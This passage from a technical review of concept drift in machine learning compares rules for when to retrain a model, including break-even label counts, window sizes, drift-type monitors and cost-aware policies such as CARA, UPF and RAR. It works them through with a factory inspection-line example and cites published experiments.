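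The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Without updates, the model's score was 0.118. Recalibrating the model every quarter reduced the score to 0.113. Refitting it every quarter on only the latest quarter's patients left the score at 0.118, but refitting it on the latest eight quarters of patients also reduced the score to 0.113.

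These results favour recalibration when labels are scarce. However, the researchers tested each update on the next quarter's patients, whereas a hospital would wait a year to learn who had survived. All the updates would probably look less useful with that delay.

### The break-even number of labels

If the best predictions have changed, the operator may have to train a new model on items that arrived after the change. At first, the new model has so few examples to learn from that the outdated one may still be better. In *Theoretical Window Size for Classification in the Presence of Sudden Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė and Kuncheva (2010) work out when to switch to the new model.

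Let E<sub>old</sub> be the old model's error on the new distribution, and E<sub>new</sub> the error that the new model would reach with unlimited data. For many types of classifier, the new model's error after N labels is roughly

E<sub>new</sub> + f/N

where f depends on the type of classifier and the distribution but not on N. The two models are equally good when this equals E<sub>old</sub>, which gives

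N* = f / (E<sub>old</sub> − E<sub>new</sub>)

If the new model can eventually reach the lowest possible error, the denominator is the avoidable error.

In the main example, items have five measurements and the two classes form bell-shaped clusters. After the change, the clusters have moved and lie closer together. The formulas give E<sub>old</sub> = 43.5%, E<sub>new</sub> = 39.7% and f = 1.60, so N* is 42. With 42 labels, the new model only matches the old one. With 200, its error would be about 40.5%, 3 points lower than the old model's.

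If only 1% of items get labels, the operator needs 4,200 items to get 42 labels. The inspection line produces that many in less than half a week, but if the laboratory takes three weeks to return results, the operator waits almost three and a half weeks for all 42.

N* is infinite when the old model has no avoidable error. This happens if the alloys become 50/50. It also happens if the two clusters move the same distance directly towards or away from each other, because the best boundary stays where it was, halfway between them. If the clusters swap places, the old model does worse than chance and almost any replacement is better.

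Žliobaitė and Kuncheva tested the rule on six datasets. The moving hyperplane stream rotates the line between two classes. The SEA stream labels an item by whether two of its inputs add up to more than a threshold, which changes over time. The votes and ionosphere datasets contain real records of votes in the American Congress and of radar signals, with artificial drift. The figures are error rates:

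| Dataset | Keep the old model | Keep adding new data | Replace at once | Switch at N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped clusters | 20.5% | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| STAGGER | 48.9% | 31.0% | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Moving hyperplane | 51.4% | 31.8% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| SEA | 11.1% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Votes | 15.0% | 12.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Ionosphere | 28.6% | 26.9% | 27.9% | 26.5% |

Switching at N* was the best policy on five datasets, although on the bell-shaped clusters its lead over adding new data wasn't statistically significant. Replacing the model at once was best on STAGGER, where the rules differ greatly from each other and the labels contain no noise, so a new model is useful after very few examples.

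The experiments assume that the operator knows when each change happened and gets a label right after every prediction. Even with this information, the program had to estimate N* from a few new items and tended to switch too early.

Žliobaitė and Kuncheva argue that slow detection may do no harm, because the old model is better until N* anyway. They add that small changes are harder to detect but have a larger N*, which allows more time. However, halving the avoidable error only doubles N*, while halving the rise in error roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. If the error rises from 10% to 13% and all of the rise is avoidable, then with f = 1.60, N* is 53, but detecting the rise takes about 670 labels. So a simple model could be ready to replace the old one long before anyone detected the change. A model with 100 inputs instead of five would have an f of about 39 by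 the same formula and an N* of about 1,300, leaving time to detect the change first.

### How much old data to keep

Instead of waiting for an alarm, an operator can retrain regularly on a moving window of the latest labelled items. A short window adapts quickly but gives a poorly trained model, while a long one does the reverse. For a sudden change that leaves the task equally difficult, Kuncheva and Žliobaitė, in *On the Window Size for Classification in Changing Environments*, derive the best fixed window over a period of T items:

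N<sub>opt</sub> = 2 × √(T × f / (E<sub>old</sub> − E<sub>new</sub>))

For gradual change, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the error from training on the last r items as roughly

√(ν/r) + r × Δ

Here ν measures the complexity of the model class, and Δ is the most the distribution can change from one item to the next. The first term is the error from having too few examples, and the second is the error from using outdated ones. The best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)<sup>1/3</sup>, so if the drift is eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long.

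Δ is usually unknown, so their algorithm doesn't use it. It starts with the newest item and keeps doubling the window as long as the latest r items and the latest 2r items give similar results for every model in the class. Apart from a negligible extra term, its error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift in advance.

When labels are scarce, the formula suggests using a window with fewer labels that covers more items. If only 1% of items are labeled, the distribution can change 100 times as much between one label and the next as it would if every item were labeled. The best window then contains about 1/22 as many labels but covers nearly five times as many items. *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (2020) found the same tendency in experiments, with smaller windows working better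 as labels became scarcer.

Kuncheva and Žliobaitė found the opposite on records of Australian electricity prices. When they kept half of the records, the best window was a single item, with an error of 20.7%. When they kept a tenth, the best was 100 items, with an error of 36.2%. This is probably because successive prices tend to move the same way, so the latest label predicts the next one very well, but only if it is very recent.

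An analyst can give older data less weight instead of dropping it entirely, as a window does. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) treats drift as the sum of many small random changes and derives the best weight for each past period. If sampling error is much larger than the drift, pooling all the data works best. If drift dominates, the best weights may fall almost entirely on the latest period or decline exponentially with age, depending on how the random changes carry over from one period to the next.

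In practice, trying several options on recent data may be enough. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares language models trained on the last five years of text with models trained on all earlier text. The shorter period usually gave better predictions of the next year's web pages and medical papers, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. The model that had done better in the latest yearly evaluation was the right choice in 97% of cases.

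### Diagnosing the drift first

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, proposes a monitor that identifies the type of drift so that the operator can choose a response. It compares a reference window with a recent one by training two classifiers to guess which window an item came from. One sees only the input, X, and the other sees both X and the true label, Y. If L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> are their average log losses on items they haven't trained on, the two statistics are

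input statistic = ln 2 − L<sub>1</sub>

conditional statistic = L<sub>1</sub> − L<sub>2</sub>

Guessing at random gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, so the input statistic measures how much the inputs reveal about the window. The conditional statistic measures how much the labels add once the inputs are known. With ideal classifiers it is zero under virtual drift, however far the inputs have moved. On the inspection line, ideal classifiers would give these values:

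| Change | Input statistic | Conditional statistic | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alloys become 50/50 | 0.051 | 0 | 0 |
| A's fault rate rises to 20% | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| A's fault rate rises to 60% | 0 | 0.156 | 16 points |
| The alloys become 50/50 and A's fault rate rises to 60% | 0.051 | 0.126 | 10 points |

The monitor reports real drift if the conditional statistic is high enough, and virtual drift if only the input statistic is. Retraining after real drift, as Oda recommends, doesn't always help. If a monitor were sensitive enough to detect the rise to 20%, Oda's rule would lead to retraining, but the new model would make exactly the same predictions as the old one.

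The monitor's third possible result is "incomparable", which it returns when the input statistic exceeds 90% of ln 2. The two statistics can't add up to more than ln 2, so when the inputs alone almost identify the window, the conditional statistic has to be small whether or not P(Y|X) has changed. If the factory switched entirely to alloy C, for example, the conditional statistic would be zero whatever the new fault rate. When the result is "incomparable", the operator should collect data or choose a new reference window.

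In a companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) proves that a poor input-only classifier can inflate the conditional statistic, while a poor classifier of inputs and labels can only reduce it. A false report of real drift is therefore a reason to improve the input-only classifier.

The main benchmark has four kinds of artificial stream, with ten runs of each. Two have real drift (SEA and STAGGER), one has virtual drift and one has no drift. Each stream has 20,000 items, and any change comes halfway through. The table compares the monitor with several detectors, including Page–Hinkley, another detector that watches errors:

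| Detector | False alarms | Missed drifts | Correct type | Delay (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| Discriminative Drift Detector | 0% | All real drifts | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% on SEA | 100% | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

The scores of 50% are partly due to how Oda assigns drift types. Those detectors don't report a type, so Oda counts every alarm from an error-based detector as indicating real drift, and every alarm from the Discriminative Drift Detector as indicating virtual drift. Oda's reimplementation of WATCH was much faster on sharp changes, with delays of 34 to 51 items on STAGGER.

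A further experiment tested whether the diagnosis leads to better decisions. Each retraining used 2,000 labels. The table shows accuracy, and the last column counts the labels used for retraining after virtual drift:

| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Virtual drift | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the diagnosis | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | None |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
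| Retrain once, at the known time of a real change | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Keep the old model, with or without reweighting | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | None |

On real drift, following the diagnosis did as well as retraining after every alarm. On virtual drift, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and gained 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

The saving is probably smaller than it looks, because the count leaves out the labels the monitor needs. The conditional statistic requires true labels from the recent window, so the operator may already have collected many of the 2,000 labels.

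Late labels also delay the diagnosis of real drift. The monitor normally took 1,300 items to detect it, but 2,300 when labels were 1,000 items late and 3,300 when they were 2,000 items late. Late labels did not slow the detection of virtual drift, because the input statistic doesn't use labels. A mixed drift could therefore look virtual at first, and the operator might keep a failing model until the new labels arrived.

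Artificial streams are useful here because the researcher knows the true type of every drift, which is rare with real data. But there were only 40 runs, so the results are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%. None of the changes came close to triggering the "incomparable" verdict. Oda also ran the monitor on a stream of insect measurements with five known changes, and it identified all five as mixed. The streams can't show how often drift is virtual in practice, or how much a new model typically gains when drift is virtual.

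In the virtual stream, the old model was already almost as good as a new one, so retraining could reduce error only slightly. Other virtual drifts do justify retraining. The temperature classifier needed a new cut-off when middle parts became common, and reweighting the old labels was enough to find it. The classifier that wrongly accepts C parts has 6 points of avoidable error once they make up 30% of production, and it needs new labels from C parts. Both drifts are virtual because the fault rates haven't changed, so a policy of keeping the model after every virtual drift would leave these errors uncorrected.

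### Is there enough new data to retrain?

The formula for N* requires three numbers that an operator rarely knows. *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) presents CALIPER, a method that instead checks whether the data since an alarm is regular enough to learn from. It is designed for forecasting series such as sensor readings.

CALIPER predicts each new reading from earlier ones, giving more weight to moments when the readings were similar to the current ones. It repeats this with seven settings, from equal weights for all moments to a strong preference for the most similar. It recommends retraining when two conditions hold:

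- Even at the strictest setting, the effective sample size is at least 3 × (d + 1), where d is the number of measurements in each reading.
- The total prediction error never rises as the preference for similar moments gets stronger.

If similar situations lead to similar outcomes, the reasoning goes, a new model has a pattern to learn.

Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed number of readings after each alarm, and with updating the model continually. The table gives some of the average squared errors with ADWIN as the detector:

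| Data and model | CALIPER | 128 readings | 512 readings | 2,048 readings | Continual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human movement, neural network | 7.1 | 9.9 | 23.9 | 11.0 | 412.6 |
| Chemical plant, neural network | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 3.70 |
| Chemical plant, kernel ridge regression | 2.06 | 1.85 | 2.12 | 2.75 | 1.78 |

The best fixed number of readings varied between datasets and models, and CALIPER usually came close to it without any tuning. But for kernel ridge regression on the chemical plant data, continual updates and a fixed 128 readings both did better than CALIPER.

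CALIPER doesn't compare the new model with the old one, so it can indicate that there is enough data to train on but not that the replacement will be more accurate. It also relies on labels arriving automatically, as they do in forecasting, where the next reading is the label. On the inspection line, the operator would have to break parts to get labels. The operator could still train a new model in the background and score both models on each week's random tests before the new one is trained on the results (test-then-train evaluation).

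## When is retraining worth its cost?

A new model can make fewer mistakes than the old one and still cost more than it saves. Over a horizon of several weeks or months, the operator wants to minimise

total cost = cost of all mistakes + cost of all retrainings

where

cost of one retraining = labels + computing + validation + deployment

Which of these four terms matters most depends on the organisation. On the inspection line, labels are a large part of the cost. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues report in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* that at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, putting a new model into production costs far more than computing and labels. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system that predicts how fast a computing job will run on different hardware. Its labels are free because each job's speed is measured when it runs.

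The cost of retraining includes the cost of labels only if they were bought for retraining. The factory pays for its 100 weekly tests whether it retrains or not, so their cost doesn't affect the decision.

### The payback time

Suppose alloy A's fault rate has risen from 5% to 60% and the mix of alloys hasn't changed. The old model makes 5,400 mistakes a week and a new one would make 3,800, so retraining saves 1,600 dollars a week. Computing, validation and deployment cost 8,000 dollars, and 1,000 labels cost another 5,000. The factory recovers the 13,000 dollars in just over eight weeks. If the foundry expects to fix the alloy next month, the operator should keep the old model.

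The same bill gives very different answers for other changes:

| Change | Extra mistakes a week | Mistakes a new model avoids | Weeks to recover 13,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alloys become 50/50 | 750 | 0 | Never |
| A's fault rate rises to 20% | 1,200 | 0 | Never |
| A's fault rate rises to 60% | 4,400 | 1,600 | 8.1 |
| The alloys become 50/50 and A's fault rate rises to 60% | 3,500 | 1,000 | 13 |

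When the alloy mix shifts to 50/50, an operator who looked only at the rise in error would wrongly expect to recover the cost of retraining in about 17 weeks.

The calculation is simpler with a cost ratio, the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. A week of nothing but mistakes would cost the factory 10,000 dollars, so its cost ratio is 1.3. Then

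periods needed to recover the cost = cost ratio / avoidable error

which is 1.3 / 0.16, or 8.1 weeks, as before.

The eight weeks start when the new model goes into use. If the laboratory takes three weeks to return the labels and validation takes another four, the new conditions have to last about 15 weeks in total.

The operator could also buy fewer labels. The classifier only needs to learn that most A parts are faulty. A random sample of 100 parts contains about 80 A parts, and there is a 96% chance that most of those are faulty. If most are sound, the new model makes the same predictions as the old one. If we ignore the small risk of a wrong conclusion about alloy B, the bill falls to 8,500 dollars and the payback time to about five and a half weeks. The other 900 labels cost 4,500 dollars and add only about 70 dollars a week to the expected saving, so it would take more than a year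 to recover their cost.

### How long will the new conditions last?

The operator usually has to decide without knowing this. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) study when in the life of a concept to spend money on training if drift is sudden. In their model, each concept lasts for a random time, training reduces the error with diminishing returns, and average spending is limited.

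One policy is to train at the maximum rate as soon as a new concept begins, and then stop. Beytur and colleagues prove that this is optimal if and only if a concept's expected remaining life shrinks as the concept ages. A supply contract with a fixed end date meets this condition, because each passing week leaves one week less for a new model to be useful.

When most changes are brief, waiting can be more profitable than retraining at once. Suppose that 80% of the jumps in A's fault rate come from a bad batch that is gone in two weeks, and the other 20% come from a new supplier who stays for a year. The average jump lasts 12 weeks, which is longer than the payback time. Retraining at once therefore saves an average of 1,600 × 12 = 19,200 dollars and costs 13,000, a gain of 6,200. An operator who waits two weeks retrains only if the jump persists. The average gain is then 0.2 × (1,600 × 50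 − 13,000) = 13,400 dollars, more than twice as much.

This example assumes that a new model is available immediately and that switching back to the old one is free. Beytur and colleagues also assume that data from the new concept is available without delay. On the inspection line, the operator has to wait for labels and might as well use that time to find out whether the change comes from a bad batch.

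### Fixed schedules

Slow drift offers no obvious moment to retrain. Suppose a furnace is gradually losing heat, and the avoidable error grows by one percentage point a week after each retraining. Retraining every n weeks costs 13,000/n dollars a week. The avoidable error averages n/2 points, which costs 50n dollars a week. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, so

best interval = √(2 × cost ratio / weekly growth in avoidable error)

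For the factory, the best retraining interval is √(2 × 1.3 / 0.01), or about 16 weeks. If the furnace deteriorated four times as fast, the interval would be half as long.

There is little sign that people choose their schedules this way. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) retrained at intervals from an hour to several months, and none of them reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. They mostly did what was convenient. For example, one team's training job took three to four hours, so the team started each job when the last one finished. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) adds that engineers don't know how the interval affects how well their models predict. Monthly retraining may leave a model out of date, but hourly retraining may use data that nobody has had time to check.

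A retraining schedule chosen for convenience can still be sensible. Every night, the hardware system in *Look Before You Launch* trains a new model on roughly 750,000 job attempts from the previous 30 days, keeping back the latest day's jobs as a test set. Because its labels are free and its pipeline is automatic, the cost ratio is probably so low that choosing the interval more carefully would save very little.

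Schedules also suit the people who provide the labels. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Time to Retrain?*, based on work at the telecoms company Ericsson, that experts prefer to label several items in one planned session. Many detectors that work with few labels need them one at a time and without warning. Pham and colleagues' method, CDSeer, instead groups recent inputs into clusters and selects a predictable sample from them for labelling, at most about 1% of the data.

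### Schedules against alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by two kinds of alarm, in 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm goes off when the error over the last 200 items passes a threshold, and the other is ADWIN, which compares older errors with newer ones. The data came from an artificial stream and from real records of network attacks and loans, to which Dasari added drift. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. Labels arrived immediately, but the old model stayed in use while its replacement was being trained and deployed.

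When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, retraining on a schedule gave higher accuracy than retraining on either alarm under abrupt and gradual drift, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on the artificial stream. The alarms did better only when two concepts kept alternating.

When the model also learned a little from every labelled item, the choice of retraining policy hardly mattered. In 54 comparisons, no policy beat another, or beat never retraining, by a margin Dasari considered practically significant. Learning from each item is a cheap solution if every item is labelled promptly and the organisation allows a live model to change. BGL BNP Paribas doesn't allow this, because its security rules forbid feeding live data to a model without manual checks.

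The fixed schedule's success is weaker evidence than it looks. Dasari capped the number of retrainings and judged each policy by its accuracy after the drift, so policies got no credit for leaving retrainings unused, and ADWIN left many unused. The comparison therefore shows how to use a set number of retrainings, but not whether they were worthwhile.

The threshold alarm was also too sensitive. On the artificial stream, its threshold was an error of 27%, only about 3 points above the normal error of about 24%. Chance alone typically moves the error measured over 200 items by about that much, so the error would exceed the threshold about one time in eight even without drift. This probably explains why most of the alarm's retrainings happened before the drift began and were wasted.

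Slow deployment can also disrupt a retraining schedule. Dasari's simulator doesn't start a retraining while another is in progress, so if each one takes 520 steps and the schedule calls for one every 500, the simulator skips every other retraining.

### Ten days for labels and four weeks for deployment

Simonetto and colleagues measured the effect of such delays at BGL BNP Paribas. The bank's model predicts whether a transaction should be accepted or refused. True labels typically take 10 days to arrive, and a new model then takes 28 days to validate and deploy. From a set of 1,093,587 transactions covering 5.6 years, the researchers used 400,000 to train a similar model and the rest to test retraining policies.

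Simonetto and colleagues scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing. The best policy scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. This small difference matters because the whole benefit of retraining is also small. They calculate that ignoring the delays overestimates the benefit by up to 39.86%. That figure fits a score of about 0.578 for a model that is never retrained, which would put the gain at 0.013 without delays and 0.0095 with them.

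They also estimate that 0.01 on this scale corresponds to about 3,000 transactions. If that refers to the whole test period, retraining with realistic delays corrected something like 2,900 decisions, or about 90 for each of the 32 retrainings. Each retraining would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than about 90 wrong decisions do.

The detector HDDM-W scored better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. Schedules did best for budgets of up to seven retrainings, and error-based detectors matched or beat them for budgets above 22. These results are more favourable to alarms than Dasari's, partly because Simonetto and colleagues gave credit for retraining less often. However, they tried many more detector settings than schedules and picked the best results on the test data, which gave the detectors more chances to score well by luck.

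Delays can also eliminate the benefit of retraining. On records of Australian electricity prices, with the bank's delays of 10 and 28 days, no policy did better than keeping the original model, not even retraining every 10 days. When the researchers cut the delays to one day for labels and nine for deployment, error-based detectors gave the best results for budgets of 12 or more retrainings. For smaller budgets, never retraining was still best.

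### Early cost-aware rules

A cost-aware rule compares the expected benefit of each retraining with its cost. According to Regol and colleagues, whose own method comes next, Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015) proposed a framework that treats retraining as an investment and measures its return. An organisation can use this framework to assess its retraining decisions, but the framework doesn't include a method for making them.

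In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe CARA, an algorithm for deciding when to retrain. CARA estimates a "staleness cost", the increase in the model's mistakes on inputs like the current ones. It then uses past data to find the lowest-cost of three kinds of rule: retrain when the staleness cost passes a threshold, when the accumulated staleness cost passes a threshold, or at a fixed interval. On real datasets, the first kind was about as accurate as DDM and ADWIN and retrained less often, but it did worse than the best possible schedule when the cost of retraining was high.

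To calculate the staleness cost, CARA subtracts the model's error on its training data from its error on recent labelled data, giving more weight in both cases to items that resemble the current inputs. With ideal weights, this handles virtual drift correctly. If the mix of alloys becomes 50/50, both weighted errors are 17.5% and the staleness cost is zero.

Real drift can mislead CARA. If A's fault rate rises to 20%, the recent error is 22% and the old error is 10%, so the model appears to be 12 points stale although its avoidable error is still zero. CARA would be correct only if a new model could bring the error back down to 10%. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) criticize CARA more generally for assuming that the task stays equally difficult.

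### Forecasting the cost of each choice

Regol and colleagues avoid this assumption by forecasting the errors of the old and new models separately. They divide the stream into periods and write α for the cost ratio. Measured in units of one period with every prediction wrong, the total cost is

α × number of retrainings + sum over periods of the deployed model's error rate

Suppose A's fault rate has risen to 60% and will stay there for 20 weeks. Keeping the old model costs 20 × 0.54 = 10.8 units. Retraining at the start costs 1.3 + 20 × 0.38 = 8.9 units, so retraining is better.

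In reality, the operator doesn't know the future error rates. The method, called the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), estimates them as follows:

1. Collect the error rates of models from earlier periods on later data. The main experiments start with 21 of these.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an error rate from the period in which the model was trained, the period in which it is used, the gap between them and the latest shift in the average inputs.
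3. Turn each prediction into a range of possible error rates, using a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1.
4. Work out the distribution of the total remaining cost if the operator retrains now, and the distribution if the operator keeps the current model.
5. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining than without it.

The 95th percentile of an option's cost is the value that the cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Using it makes the rule cautious, since it counts against options with uncertain costs. Regol and colleagues also tried the median, which ignores that uncertainty. The 95th percentile gave lower costs on five of six datasets, and the median did slightly better on the sixth, which covers electricity prices.

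They tested UPF on seven datasets, two of them artificial, over eight periods each and a range of cost ratios. It had the lowest average cost on six. On the seventh, a set of flight delays, CARA's was slightly lower. The table shows the results on the electricity prices for a high and a low cost ratio. The "oracle" is the best possible schedule, chosen with full knowledge of the future.

| Policy | Retrainings (α = 0.9) | Total cost (α = 0.9) | Retrainings (α = 0.1) | Total cost (α = 0.1) |
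|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN at 5% | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Oracle | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN's rule does not depend on the cost of retraining, so it retrains equally often at every cost. That is too often when the cost is high (α = 0.9) and not often enough when it is low (α = 0.1). UPF correctly retrains more often when the cost is lower, but at α = 0.1 it still retrains less than half as often as the oracle.

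The gap between UPF and CARA at the high retraining cost may be due to chance. CARA and the oracle both kept the original model in every trial, so their total costs should have been identical on the same data, but they were 2.78 and 2.68. The policies were presumably tested on different stretches of the record. UPF's lead over CARA is 0.09, which is no larger than the difference between CARA and the oracle. The comparison also uses a modified CARA, which works with the model's estimated total error and leaves out the subtraction.

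The cost ratio may be hard to estimate. In a test on game reviews, only large errors in the ratio raised the total cost of UPF and CARA by more than 1%. Overestimating the ratio did more harm than underestimating it. On the same dataset, when the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained about as often as the oracle but at the wrong times, and it did worse than policies that retrained more often.

Two of the assumptions matter more for an operator. The first is that a new labelled dataset arrives every period, whether or not anyone retrains. In the electricity data, each dataset contains 2,000 items. On the inspection line, 2,000 labels a week would cost 10,000 dollars, as much as getting every prediction wrong, and the cost formula leaves out this expense. UPF is therefore better suited to tasks such as price forecasting, where the labels are free.

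The second assumption is that a new model is available at once. The formula uses a model trained on one period's data to make predictions for that same period. A period of 2,000 half-hourly electricity prices lasts about six weeks, and no real operator could have the new model until those weeks were over. Simonetto and colleagues found no benefit from retraining on these prices when the total delay was 38 days. The savings at the low cost ratio might therefore shrink a lot, or disappear, under delays like the bank's.

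### Retrain, alert or roll back

An operator who suspects drift can also call for a closer look, or return to an earlier model if a new one disappoints. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, built a policy called RAR that chooses between these responses. It retrains only if all three of these conditions hold:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70% of the items in the training window have labels.
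- The model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.

If there is an alarm but another condition fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model. After retraining, it tries the new model on a fifth of the incoming items, then on all of them. If the new model does clearly worse than the old one, or the inputs look corrupted, RAR rolls back to the old model.

The researchers scored each policy by

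correct predictions − C × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

where C is the price of one retraining, expressed as a number of mistakes. They used eight real streams and five that they made by adding drift or corruption to real data. Every label arrived 800 items late. The six rival policies were never responding, retraining every 2,700 items, retraining on every ADWIN alarm, alerts only, alarms followed by a trial, and a cost-aware version of the alarm policy.

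When one retraining counted as much as one mistake, RAR didn't clearly beat all of its main alternatives on any of the streams. Regular retraining or retraining on every alarm had the highest score on almost all of them. These results didn't support Sadeghian and colleagues' prediction that RAR would never be meaningfully worse than simpler policies and would sometimes be much better.

In the planned comparison, a policy designed to avoid unnecessary retraining could save very little, mainly because each retraining counted as only 0.1 to 5 mistakes. The streams contained 18,000 to over a million items, so a penalty of that size is negligible.

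RAR's precautions also did harm. Because it waited for 70% of the labels, it often trained on about 1,900 labelled items when simpler policies had 2,700. The trial rejected many new models that would have been improvements, and removing the trial raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. One full cycle of waiting for labels, retraining and testing took about 6,400 items, so on some streams the next drift arrived before RAR had finished responding to the last. RAR beat the alarm policy on two of the three streams with enough time between drifts, but on the four without enough time, it clearly lost on three and roughly tied on the other.

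Rollback didn't help as expected either. In 22 of 30 runs on a stream with subtly corrupted inputs, RAR rolled back new models after the corruption began. It still scored about 25,800 points lower than retraining on every alarm and keeping the new model.

RAR does better when retraining is expensive. On four streams there is a range of prices at which it beats never responding, regular retraining and retraining on every alarm:

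| Stream | Price of one retraining, in mistakes |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with temporary corruption and then real drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover types, with gradually added label noise | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with labels suddenly reversed | 237 to 961 |

The simpler policies do better below each range because their extra retrainings carry little penalty, and never responding does best above it. The four streams come from only two original datasets, so they are weak evidence that such ranges are common. Changing the type of classifier also reversed RAR's advantage over the alarm policy on the first stream in the table.

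The cost-aware rival isn't part of that comparison, although its rule is the closest of the seven to the payback calculation. It retrains after an alarm only if

fall in accuracy × expected number of items until the next alarm ≥ C

It beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when C was 10 or less. When C was 1,000, RAR was ahead on five streams and clearly behind on seven.

This rule has two weaknesses. It uses the average gap between past alarms to forecast how long the new conditions will last, so frequent false alarms make the forecast too short. It also treats the whole fall in accuracy as recoverable. On the inspection line, where retraining must prevent 13,000 mistakes to be worthwhile, the rule would trigger retraining for a 50/50 mix of alloys if the mix was forecast to last more than 17 weeks, although the factory would gain nothing. When A's fault rate rises to 60%, it would trigger retraining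 for a change forecast to last three weeks, although the retrained model would need eight weeks to prevent that many mistakes.

For the factory, one retraining is equivalent to 13,000 mistakes, which is also far above every range in the table. RAR retrained about 60 times on the forest data, which has 581,012 items. At the factory's rate, those retrainings would be equivalent to about 780,000 mistakes, more than if every prediction had been wrong.
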